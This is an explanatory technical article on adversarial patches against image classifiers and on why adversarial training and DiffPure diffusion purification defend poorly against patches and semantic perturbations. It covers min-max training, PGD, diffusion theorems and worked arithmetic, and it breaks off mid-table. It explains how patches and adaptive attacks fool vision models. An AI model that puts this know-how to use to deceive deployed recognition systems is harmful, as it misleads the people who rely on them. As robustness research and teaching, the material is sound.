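# Adversarial training and diffusion purification against adversarial patches, and why semantic perturbations survive them

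## Adversarial patches, semantic perturbations and the two defences

An adversarial patch is a visible region of an image, often a printed sticker in the scene, with a pattern an attacker has chosen to make an image-recognition model err. It is one kind of adversarial example, an input altered to fool a machine-learning model. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces an effective method for finding such inputs to 2013, when two research groups independently constructed them using a model's gradients (the directions in which small changes to the input raise its error). Most of the work that followed dealt with changes too faint for a person to notice. Adversarial training and diffusion purification came out of that work, and researchers have since tried both on visible patches.

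### Adversarial examples and the norm bound

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a model gets it wrong, although a person would still give it its original label. Let f(x) be the label a classifier gives an image x, and let O(x) be the label a careful person would give it (O is called the oracle). An altered image x* is an adversarial example of x if f(x*) ≠ O(x*) and O(x*) = O(x). Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) start with a broader definition in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, requiring only that f(x*) ≠ O(x*), and then narrow it.

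Nobody can compute O, so researchers limit the size of the perturbation instead, on the reasoning that a small enough change leaves the picture showing the same thing. A norm-bounded perturbation changes the pixels by at most a fixed amount ε, measured by some norm. The usual choices are L∞ (the largest change to any pixel value), L2 (the square root of the summed squared changes) and L0 (the number of pixels changed). For example, an L∞ limit of 16/255 lets each colour value change by at most 16 of its 255 steps.

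The norm of a perturbation is only a crude measure of how much it changes an image's meaning. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, a change of size 19 in the L2 norm. When they instead added random noise of the same size to the original, the goldfinch was still clearly recognizable. They also prove that constructing a distance that always agrees with the oracle is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier.

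### What a patch changes

A patch attack replaces part of the picture outright:

x' = (1 − m)·x + m·p

Here x is the original image, p holds the pixels of the patch, and the mask m is a grid with a 1 wherever the patch sits and a 0 everywhere else. The multiplication runs pixel by pixel, so the patch completely replaces the pixels it covers and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. The attacker can change only the pixels under the patch, but can set each of them to any value, with no limit on the size of the change. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels on an image of 224 by 224 covers about 5% of the area.

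Brown, Mané and colleagues introduced the attack in *Adversarial Patch* (2017). *PatchCleanser* (2021), a paper on defences, credits them with it and cites LaVAN, a patch attack on digital images that many later tests use, as concurrent work. Brown and colleagues optimised a single pattern over many photographs at random positions, sizes and angles, so that it could not depend on any one background. In their best-known demonstration, the classifier VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With the pattern printed as a sticker and laid beside the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence.

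They also measured success more systematically, on five classifiers for ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs), with 400 random test images for each patch size. A patch optimised on four of the classifiers could fool the fifth, though it had to be larger than one made with access to the target. As a control they pasted in a photograph of a real toaster, which was far less effective. This helps rule out the possibility that the classifier was merely labelling one of two objects in view. They believe, but did not test directly, that the patch works because a classifier must give one label to a picture with several things in it and so learns to pick out the most salient, and the patch is more salient than any real object. The patch had some effect on a commercial phone app, but only when it filled a large part of the frame.

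Brown and colleagues also concluded that resisting small perturbations is not enough, since an attacker may have no reason to keep a change small when no person checks the input. NIST describes a case that fits this conclusion, in which researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing web pages had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using optimisation.

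### Three uses of the word "semantic"

A semantic perturbation is a change that a person would see as part of the scene (an object, sticker, colour, shape or texture) rather than as noise. The literature uses the term for quite different attacks, so a result about one may not hold for the others.

An attacker can make a patch look natural, like an ordinary picture or object. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, notes that the original patch does not look like a real object. Brown and colleagues also tried disguising the patch as a tie-dye pattern with a peace sign, and it kept much of its effectiveness. Later designs went further. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) lists patches in the form of QR codes and patches made with generative networks to improve their visual quality, and *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) mentions naturalistic "stickers" used against object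 detectors. The RHDE attack, which Kang, Dong and colleagues (2023) use in their tests in *DIFFender*, starts from realistic stickers and searches for the best place to put them.

Making a patch look natural restricts the attacker's choice of p and does not guarantee that the patch will get past a defence. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) combines an input-processing defence with adversarial training. The defended detector kept an average precision of at least 89.62% against several natural-looking patches, where 100% means finding every object without false alarms. The patches came from earlier work, so the test does not show what an attacker could achieve by designing new ones against this defence.

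Other semantic attacks use no mask. They change the colour, shape or content of the whole image but leave it looking like a photograph. *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) compares two of these: NCF, which shifts a photograph's colours, and ACA, which alters its content. Such a change can be very large in every norm, since it may alter every pixel by a wide margin, and still look unremarkable to a viewer.

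NatADiff, Collins and colleagues' own attack, uses a diffusion model to generate a picture of one class, such as a tiger, that contains some visual structure of another. The idea comes from ordinary classifier errors. For example, a standard classifier labelled a school bus beside snowbanks as a snowplough, apparently because snowploughs and snowbanks often appear together in its training photographs. An attacker can deliberately include such a misleading cue and so does not need to add noise.

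Collins and colleagues sort adversarial samples by a different principle, namely how far the image may lie from a natural one.

| Type of sample | Which images qualify | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained | a natural image x plus a small change δ | ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x + δ) ≠ O(x + δ) |
| Unconstrained | any input that the model accepts | f(x) ≠ O(x) |
| Natural | a natural image with no perturbation | f(x) ≠ O(x) |

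Every natural sample is also a constrained one (with δ = 0), and every constrained sample is also an unconstrained one. An ordinary patch is an unconstrained sample because its perturbation exceeds any ε small enough to be invisible. The formal condition does not require an unconstrained sample to look natural, although attacks of this type usually aim for that. Natural samples are the errors that a model makes on ordinary photographs, so they need no attacker.

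### When the true label changes

If someone replaces the goldfinch with a pineapple and the model outputs "pineapple", that output is correct. The image's true label has changed, so it is no longer an adversarial example. This is a constant problem with semantic changes, because they alter the features people use to recognise objects, but it almost never arises with invisible noise.

Testers who assume that the original label still applies after a perturbation can count correct answers as errors and wrong answers as successes. Tramèr and colleagues turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, and models that were too insensitive to such changes still answered "3". They also examined a model that was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct answer on 87% of test digits under any change within a given L∞ limit. When they altered pictures by hand within that limit so that they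 showed different digits, the guarantee still held, but the model agreed with human labellers only 12% of the time.

Asking people is the only way to check whether a picture still shows the intended class after an attack adds wrong-class features. When Collins and colleagues increased the strength of the wrong class in their generator, some pictures showed both objects and some showed only the wrong one. At the milder setting they adopted, 22 participants reported the intended class in 91% of cases, the wrong class in 7% and neither in 2%.

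### Measures of success and kinds of attacker

Robust accuracy is the share of attacked inputs that the model still labels correctly. Attack success rate is the share that the model gives a label the attacker wants, which is any wrong label in an untargeted attack and a particular label, such as "toaster", in a targeted one.

Suppose a model labels 90 of 100 photographs correctly, but only 45 after an attacker alters all 100. Its robust accuracy is 45%. If every wrong answer counts as a success, the attack success rate is 55%. Assuming the attack corrected none of the model's ten original errors, that figure includes them, and the success rate on the 90 photographs the model first labelled correctly is 45 out of 90, or 50%. If the attacker's target label was "toaster" and the model gave that label 30 times, the targeted success rate is 30%. If people judge that five of the 55 altered photographs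 counted as errors do show what the model reported, only 50 genuine errors remain.

Published results differ in which images they count. Collins and colleagues count every misclassified image, so unaltered photographs already score an average "attack success" of 5.7% across their nine classifiers. Kang and colleagues test on 512 images that the undefended model labels correctly, so its accuracy is 100% before any attack. Subtracting one paper's attack success rate from 100% therefore does not give a figure directly comparable with the other's robust accuracy.

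How well a defence works depends on what the attacker knows. NIST defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, and a black-box attacker as one with little or no knowledge, who may still be able to submit inputs and read the outputs. In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares the attack on one model and tries it on another. An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence. In an early example, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) report in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that their network for CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, kept 64% accuracy against transfer attacks but 46% against an attacker with full access to it.

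Tests of purification can also mislead, because an attacker may know the classifier completely but ignore the purifier in front of it. Such an attack is white-box for the classifier but not adaptive. If the defence holds, the result shows only that it stops an attacker who did not plan for it, whereas an attack that succeeds without any knowledge of the defence does reveal a weakness. NIST notes that the field has a history of publishing defences after weak tests and then seeing stronger attacks break them, and it calls for strong adaptive tests of every new defence.

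### The two defences

Adversarial training searches a fixed set of allowed changes for those that most raise the model's error on each training image, then trains the model to label the changed images correctly. The search usually uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps that raise the error and, after each step, moves the change back into the allowed set if it has left.

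Diffusion purification cleans the image before the classifier labels it, and leaves the classifier unchanged. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) proposed a version called DiffPure, which adds a measured amount of noise to the input and then removes it with a diffusion model, a generative model trained to turn noise into realistic images.

Adversarial training and diffusion purification were originally developed for norm-bounded perturbations. *IAP* (2025), a paper on patch attacks, notes this about earlier purification methods, and Kang and colleagues note it about earlier diffusion-based defences, including DiffPure. Adversarial training can reduce a model's sensitivity to the changes it was trained on, while DiffPure can remove structure from the image. Whether either defence works against a sticker, a colour shift or a feature borrowed from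 another class depends on whether it removes enough of the change to stop the model from erring.

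## How adversarial training works and which changes it covers

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to lower its average loss on the training images. The loss is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Adversarial training instead lowers the loss on attacked copies of those images, and the developer must decide beforehand which alterations the attack may use.

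### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues put the goal into one formula:

min over θ of E [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, x for an image, y for its correct label and L for the loss. E is the average over images, S is the set of allowed changes, and δ is one change in S. In their experiments, S contains every change within an L∞ limit of ε.

The inner maximization is an attack that holds the weights fixed and searches for the allowed change that increases the loss most. The outer minimization is the training, which adjusts the weights to make this worst-case loss as small as possible. If the worst-case loss on an image were close to zero, no change in S could fool the network on that image, whatever method the attacker used. This is a stronger goal than resisting a list of known attacks. The worst case is hard to find because a deep network's loss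 has many separate peaks within S, and a search that climbs one may miss a higher one.

### The PGD loop

PGD approximates the inner maximum. For each batch of training images, the loop runs as follows:

1. Start from a random change δ inside S.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value. Raise a value by a fixed step α where its gradient is positive, and lower it by α where its gradient is negative. Only the sign of the gradient counts.
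3. Project the result back into S. With an L∞ limit, this means cutting any change larger than ε back to ε.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.
5. Update the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, and go on to the next batch.

Steps 2 and 3 together are the update δ ← proj_S(δ + α · sign(∇L(θ, x + δ, y))), where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the pixels.

For CIFAR10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 and a limit of 8, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255. If the random start raises one value by 3 and its gradient stays positive, the change grows to 5, then 7, then 9, which the projection cuts back to 8. The change then stays at 8 unless the gradient changes sign.

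Repeating the step matters. An attack that takes a single large step in the direction of the gradient's sign needs much less computation, but networks trained on it at large limits overfitted to the narrow range of examples it produces and had no resistance to PGD. Step 5 also needs justification, because the weights affect which change is worst. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient at an exact maximum of the inner problem gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold for these networks, and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

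Adversarial training needs a lot of computation and large networks. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that a training iteration with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks learned to give every image the same label.

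### Robustness inside the allowed set

The evidence for robustness from PGD training is empirical. The attacks tried so far fail on some share of images, but nobody has proved that the trained network resists every change in S. To support their trust in PGD, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would do no better.

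That conjecture has held up fairly well for their own CIFAR10 network. Its accuracy was 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. The public leaderboard RobustBench tests models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and lists the network's accuracy as 44.04%. An ordinary network on the same leaderboard labels 94.78% of unaltered images correctly and 0.00% of attacked ones.

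The leaderboard's best results have since risen a good deal. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compiled them in July 2026:

| Dataset and L∞ limit | Best robust accuracy | Same model, unaltered images | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR100, 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

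All three leading models use *MeanSparse* (2024), a step applied after training to networks that are already robust. The newest entry on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so these figures may not include later work. The last two columns show a loss of ordinary accuracy, though part of that gap comes from differences in architecture. Bunzel finds that the 30 robust ImageNet models lose an average of 8.5 percentage points compared with ordinary models of the same architecture.

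More computing power will probably not close the remaining gap. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, found that extra computation helps adversarial training less than it helps standard training. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a CIFAR10 model to 74% accuracy on attacked images, and the curves they fitted to many smaller runs level off near 90%. In a small test, people also scored about 90% on the attacked images, because roughly a tenth of those images no longer fitted their original labels. The changed-label problem therefore arises even at a limit of 8/255.

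Those figures all describe performance inside S. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call robustness to a norm limit necessary but not sufficient for general robustness, and consider even that problem largely unsolved. Performance can fall quickly just outside S. Mądry and colleagues trained a handwritten-digit classifier with a limit of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its accuracy dropped sharply soon after the attack exceeded that limit.

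### How far a patch lies outside the set

A 224-by-224 colour image has 50,176 pixels with three values each, or 150,528 values in all, each scaled to between 0 and 1. A 50-by-50 patch covers 2,500 pixels, or 7,500 values.

| | Any change within 8/255 | Patch of 50 by 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Values it can alter | 150,528 | 7,500 |
| Largest change to one value | 0.031 | 1 |
| Largest L2 size | 12.2 | 86.6 |

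If n values each change by c, the L2 size of the change is c·√n. This gives 0.0314 × √150,528 ≈ 12.2 for the faint change and 1 × √7,500 ≈ 86.6 for the patch. The patch alters only one value in twenty, but it can change each by 32 times the limit. With the limit of 4/255 that is usual for ImageNet, the faint change has an L2 size of only 6.1.

A real patch will seldom reach 86.6, since that requires every covered value to flip from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. On a mid-grey background no value can move by more than 0.5, so the largest possible L2 size is 43.3. Even a pale patch that shifts each covered value by only 0.15 has an L2 size of 13.0, which is more than the faint change can reach, and the shift is more than four times the L∞ limit. Training with an L2 limit does not help much either. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) used an L2 limit of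 1 for a subset of ImageNet, which is less than the change of √3 ≈ 1.73 from turning a single pixel from black to white.

Raising ε until S contains patches would not work, because an L∞ limit of 1 allows any image to become any other image, and no classifier can withstand that. Even at a limit of 0.5, as Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey. Accuracy collapses at still smaller limits. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that PGD training on CIFAR10 gives an accuracy under AutoAttack of 46.95% at 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255, which is close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

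The arithmetic shows that the training objective does not constrain the network's behaviour under a patch. The network may still withstand one, because robustness sometimes carries over to changes not covered in training. The digit classifier, trained with an L∞ limit, also kept good accuracy against PGD attacks with an L2 limit. Experiments are needed to tell whether something similar happens with patches. In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) found PGD training of limited use against three well-known physical attacks.

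### One strong feature and many weak ones

A small linear model shows how training on faint changes affects a classifier, and why the benefit may not extend to patches. The classifier multiplies each of 101 image features by a weight and adds the results. One strong feature has weight 1, and 100 weak features have weight 0.05 each. A positive total means the correct class.

An attacker who can change every feature by 0.1 pushes each one in the harmful direction. The strong feature moves the score by 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, and the weak features together move it by 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5. Five sixths of the total shift of 0.6 therefore comes from features that hardly matter individually.

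Adversarial training trains the model against that attacker. If a weak feature favours the correct class by 0.05 on average, each unit of weight on it adds an average of 0.05 to the score of an ordinary image, but the attacker can subtract 0.1. The feature therefore does more harm than good under attack, and training drives its weight towards zero. The strong feature has a typical value of 1 and loses only 0.1 under attack, so it keeps its weight. After training, the same attack shifts the score by just 0.1.

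A patch can make a large change in one place. If it moves the strong feature by 1, the score moves by 1, as it did before training. If an image scores 0.5 under both versions of the classifier, the faint attack lowers the original version's score to −0.1, which is a mistake, but lowers the trained version's score only to 0.4. The patch lowers both scores to −0.5, so both versions misclassify the image.

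The example assumes that the patch can affect the strong feature, which may not be true of a sticker in the corner of a photograph. It also treats the features as fixed, but a deep network learns its own.

Tsipras and colleagues proved results for a model of this kind. One feature equals the label, +1 or −1, with probability 95%, and many other noisy features each lean very slightly towards the label. With 10,000 weak features that lean by 0.04, averaging them gives more than 99% accuracy. An attacker who shifts every feature by 0.08 reverses the lean, and accuracy falls below 1%. Any classifier with at least 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. Adversarial training (of a standard linear classifier, in their proof) makes the classifier ignore the weak features, which gives 95% ordinary and robust accuracy for every limit below 1. At a limit of 1 the attacker can cancel the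 strong feature, so the guarantee no longer holds. They saw a similar pattern in a linear classifier trained to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training put weight even on pixels only weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training dropped those pixels.

### Robust features and what people see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) extended this idea to deep networks in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They defined a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. The label y is either +1 or −1. A feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, meaning it tends to agree with the label. A useful feature is robust if the average of y·f(x + δ) stays positive when an attacker picks the worst δ from an allowed set for each image. Otherwise, it is non-robust.

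Their main experiment tested whether non-robust features carry real information. They changed CIFAR10 training images slightly so that an ordinary network assigned each one to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled the images with that class. The new labels look wrong to a person, but a fresh network trained on this set scored 63.3% on normal test images, compared with 95.3% after normal training. When a fixed rule determined the new class, so that the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer, the score was still 43.7%. The slight changes must therefore have contained patterns that help to classify real photographs.

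Ilyas and colleagues also built images that kept mainly the features an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on those images, with no attacks, produced a fairly robust classifier, which fits the idea that adversarial training works by discouraging non-robust features. They acknowledge that adversarial examples may also have other causes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for examples that exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights.

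Whether a feature counts as robust depends on the allowed set of changes. A feature that detects wheels may be robust to any change of 8/255. If the set also includes patches, an attacker can cover a wheel or print a fake one, and the feature may no longer be robust.

The features that remain after adversarial training look more meaningful to people. Tsipras and colleagues plotted the gradient of the loss as an image to show which pixels most affect a network's answer. The image looked like noise for ordinary networks, but followed edges and other visible parts of the object for adversarially trained ones. When they ran PGD with limits much larger than those used in training, attacks on ordinary networks produced noisy versions of the original image, while attacks on robust networks often produced what looked like a picture of another class. An attacker with no limit on the size of the change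 can therefore use a robust network's gradients to find visible features of the wrong class.

Later work qualifies this finding. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) reports that gradients look most meaningful in models with an intermediate level of robustness. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers tested matched people's choices about half the time. The average had to be close to 50%, since one of the two classifiers always disagreed with the person, but no classifier did notably better or worse than the others. Seventeen other robust models, not used to make the pictures, agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while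 people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Robust models seem to use some of the same features as people, but they do not place the boundaries between classes where people do.

### Replacing the set with patches

Nothing in the min-max formula requires S to be a norm limit. Mądry and colleagues chose theirs as a stand-in for visual similarity and named richer choices as future work. For patches, S can be the set of all changes of the form

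δ = m·(p − x)

where the mask m marks a square of a given size anywhere in the image and p holds any valid pixel values. Adding this δ to x gives the patched image from the previous section.

For patches, the loop's gradient step must change only the pixels under the mask, and its projection must keep each pixel value between 0 and 1 instead of close to the original. The attack must also set the patch's position, which small changes to pixel values cannot do. A 50 by 50 square fits into a 224 by 224 image in 175 × 175 = 30,625 places, so optimising a separate patch at each one would be far too slow for training.

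Wu and colleagues use small adversarial rectangles and offer two faster ways to compute them. *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (2020) optimises the content and position of a patch for each training image, so training concentrates where the network is weakest. Each patch is specific to one image, unlike the "toaster" sticker, which works across many. The paper cites earlier evidence that training on image-specific attacks also improves resistance to universal ones.

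If the new S contains only single square patches of a fixed size, the training objective still doesn't cover a larger patch, two patches at once or a shift in the colours of the whole picture.

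## How DiffPure works and what its theorems show

Diffusion purification rebuilds every input as an ordinary-looking image before classification, so unlike adversarial training, it doesn't require the defender to choose in advance a set of changes to defend against. The changes it removes depend on what the diffusion model has learned about images and how much noise the defender adds.

### How a diffusion model works

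A diffusion model generates images by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. To train one, developers first work in the other direction and bury real images in noise. Each step of this forward process shrinks every pixel value slightly and adds a small random amount:

x_i = √(1 − β_i)·x_{i−1} + √β_i·z_i

Here z_i is Gaussian noise, drawn separately for each pixel value from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The small number β_i sets the amount of noise added in step i. After about 1,000 steps, almost nothing of the picture remains.

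Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, treat these steps as one continuous process that runs from t = 0 (the original image) to t = 1 (pure noise). Many small Gaussian draws add up to one large one, so a single formula gives the noisy image at any time t:

x(t) = √α(t)·x(0) + √(1 − α(t))·ε

The factor α(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ β(s) ds) falls from 1 to almost 0, and ε is one draw of Gaussian noise.

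Only the reverse process requires learning. Let p_t(x) be the probability density of images that carry the noise of time t. The reverse process uses the score, ∇ log p_t(x), which is the direction in which a noisy image's probability density increases fastest. There is no known formula for p_t, but a network can learn the score by training to predict the noise that developers add to training images. If the prediction ε̂ is as good as possible, the score equals −ε̂/√(1 − α(t)), so removing some of the predicted noise makes the image more probable.

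The reverse process repeats this from high noise to low and adds a little fresh noise at every step:

dx = −½β(t)·[x + 2·s(x, t)] dt + √β(t) dw

In this equation, s is the learned score, dt is a tiny step backwards in time, and dw is fresh noise. Because the noise differs between runs, two runs from the same noisy image end in slightly different pictures. The model's image prior, which is the probability it assigns to an image, determines what the denoiser keeps as real structure and what it removes as noise.

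### The DiffPure procedure

To generate a new picture, a diffusion model starts from pure noise at t = 1. DiffPure starts partway, from a noisy version of the input:

1. Take the input x_a, whether or not anyone has attacked it.
2. Add noise up to a chosen level t*, using x(t*) = √α(t*)·x_a + √(1 − α(t*))·ε.
3. Run the reverse process from t* back to 0. Nie and colleagues use steps of 0.001, so t* = 0.15 takes 150 steps.
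4. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

A one-pixel picture shows how purification can succeed or fail. Suppose natural pictures of one class have the value 1, those of another class have the value −1, and both are equally common. An attacker lowers a 1 to 0.8. With t* = 0.15 and a perfect denoiser, purification removes the perturbation and returns exactly 1 about 92% of the time. If the attacker instead lowers the value to −0.8, purification returns −1 about 92% of the time, which is a natural picture of the wrong class.

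Too much noise also causes mistakes. With t* = 0.5, a value of 0.8 comes back as 1 only about 53% of the time, because hardly any of the input is left. *NADD* (2026) calls it a "purification error" when the purified image belongs to a different class from the original.

DiffPure needs no retraining because the diffusion model and the classifier can be trained separately. The diffusion model learns from ordinary images, without attacks or reference to any classifier. It also outputs ordinary images, which any existing classifier for such images can take as input. Nie and colleagues downloaded ready-made diffusion models for all three of their datasets. They also put DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained classifier, which improved robust accuracy. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, protected speech-command classifiers in the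 same way with an existing diffusion model for sound.

DiffPure's diffusion model has to suit the images it will receive. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) notes that such models tend to produce images similar to their training data. Purification can therefore cause the classifier to mislabel an unfamiliar picture that it would otherwise have labelled correctly. DiffPure is also slow. On the graphics processor that Nie and colleagues used, one ImageNet picture took 0.06 seconds without DiffPure and 17 seconds with it at t* = 0.15.

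### Theorem 3.1 and the gap between distributions

Nie and colleagues support the method with two theorems. Theorem 3.1 compares clean images, with distribution p, and adversarial images, with distribution q. It measures the gap between them by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(p(x)/q(x)) over images drawn from p. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are the same. If p_t and q_t are the distributions after noising to time t, then

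∂D_KL(p_t‖q_t)/∂t ≤ 0

with equality only when p_t = q_t. The proof gives the exact rate, −½β(t) times the average squared difference between the scores of the two distributions. A squared difference is never negative, so the gap can only shrink. Nie and colleagues conclude that the noise washes out adversarial perturbations.

However, the proof's only assumptions about q are that it is smooth and falls off quickly, so the theorem would also hold if p were a distribution of cat photographs and q a distribution of dog photographs. The data-processing inequality, a more general result from information theory, already implies that passing two distributions through the same random process cannot increase the KL divergence between them.

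Suppose one pixel value follows a bell curve with standard deviation 0.5, and a second distribution is the same curve shifted. The KL divergence between them is the squared shift divided by twice the variance. A faint adversarial shift of 0.063 gives 0.0079, and a shift of 1, standing in for the difference between two classes, gives 2. Noising to t* = 0.15 cuts both divergences by the same 52%, to 0.0038 and 0.96. This helps the defender against a faint perturbation because its divergence starts very small and soon becomes negligible, while the divergence between classes is still large, but a high-contrast patch starts with a large divergence too.

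Theorem 3.1 also concerns distributions, not single images. If p_t and q_t are nearly equal at t*, a good reverse process will turn adversarial inputs into images that look like real photographs, but this does not guarantee that each image shows what its original showed.

Experiments suggest that the shrinking gap explains only part of DiffPure's performance. When Nie and colleagues used a deterministic reverse process, which adds no fresh noise, robust accuracy on CIFAR10 fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. The forward process was unchanged, so the gap at t* was too. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, accept the theorem but point out that nobody had properly tested how much the shrinking gap contributes to robustness. They attribute most of the robustness to randomness, which makes it hard for an attacker to find the most damaging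 direction.

Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, measured the gap between adversarial and clean images with the Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard measure of how much two collections of images differ. Purification brought adversarial images closer to clean ones as a group, but a smaller distance did not consistently go with higher robustness across several purification methods and noise levels.

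### Theorem 3.2 and the distance to the clean image

Theorem 3.2 is about single images. Let x be the clean image, ε_a the perturbation and x̂(0) the purified image. With probability at least 1 − δ,

‖x̂(0) − x‖ ≤ ‖ε_a‖ + √(e^{2γ(t*)} − 1)·C_δ + γ(t*)·C_s

where ‖·‖ is the L2 norm and γ(t*) = ½∫₀^{t*} β(s) ds grows with the noise level. The constant C_δ = √(2d + 4√(d·log(1/δ)) + 4·log(1/δ)) depends mainly on d, the number of pixel values. C_s is a limit on the score, since the theorem assumes that the score's norm never exceeds ½C_s.

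The perturbation appears in the bound at full size, whatever the noise level. The other two terms are zero at t* = 0 and grow from there, so the bound is smallest when DiffPure does nothing and returns the attacked image. The bound therefore cannot show that purification brings an image closer to the clean one. It does support the more modest point Nie and colleagues draw from it, that a large t* can move the purified image far from the clean one.

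The perturbation stays in the bound because the forward process shrinks the whole input, perturbation included, and the part of the reverse process that does not depend on the score scales it back to its original size. Everything the model has learned about images is in the score, but the proof assumes only that the score's magnitude is limited and uses no information about its direction. The bound is therefore the same even if the denoiser removes the perturbation.

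The bound is loose for a 224-by-224 colour image. Diffusion models usually scale pixel values to run from −1 to 1, which doubles the L2 sizes in the previous section. A full 8/255 perturbation then has size 24, and a full-contrast 50-by-50 patch has size 173. With t* = 0.15 and δ = 5%, the noise term adds about 286. The bound is therefore at least 310 for the faint perturbation and 459 for the patch, and the score term increases it further. A blank mid-grey picture is at most 388 away from any image, so DiffPure could return one for every patched photograph without violating the theorem.

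*LoRID* (2024) adapts Theorem 3.2 to diffusion models with discrete time steps and adds a lower bound on the reconstruction error. It also reports that looping through the early, low-noise steps several times gives a lower error than a single run with the same total number of steps.

In practice, purification moves attacked images further from the clean originals. Liu and Wei attacked CIFAR10 images with PGD at a limit of 8/255 and measured the L2 distance to the clean image before and after purification. The distance rose from 1.08 to 3.64, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Structural similarity, a measure closer to human perception on which 1 means identical, fell from 0.965 to 0.796. Nie and colleagues wrote that their purified images "match the clean images", which may be true of their general appearance but not of their pixels. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*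 (2026) likewise finds that purifiers mostly smooth or redirect perturbations and seldom restore the response to the clean input.

Liu and Wei propose a different mechanism, in which purification pulls similar images closer together. They kept the random draws fixed and purified many slightly different versions of one image. The versions started within a radius of about 1.00 of their centre and ended within 0.24. A clean image and its attacked copy therefore end up close together, though not where the clean image began, and the classifier is more likely to give them the same label. The effect is weak for changes that resemble natural variation between images. The result also applies only to small neighbourhoods, and a high-contrast patch lies well outside them.

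### How much of a patch remains after noising

A calculation for single pixels gives a more useful idea of what a patch faces than either theorem. Song and colleagues let β(t) rise in a straight line from 0.1 to 20, which gives

α(t) = exp(−0.1t − 9.95t²)

*Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (2022) confirms these settings and the pixel range from −1 to 1. Nie and colleagues took their CIFAR10 model from the code Song and colleagues released. Their models for ImageNet and CelebA-HQ portraits came from elsewhere, and the table is based on the assumption that those models follow the same schedule. On the scale from −1 to 1, an 8/255 change is 0.063 and a switch from black to white is 2.

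| t* | Where Nie and colleagues used it | √α | Standard deviation of the noise | What is left of an 8/255 change | What is left of a full-contrast change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | CIFAR10, L2 attacks | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.061 | 1.94 |
| 0.1 | CIFAR10, L∞ attacks | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.059 | 1.89 |
| 0.15 | ImageNet, L∞ attacks | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.056 | 1.77 |
| 0.5 | CelebA-HQ faces | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.018 | 0.56 |

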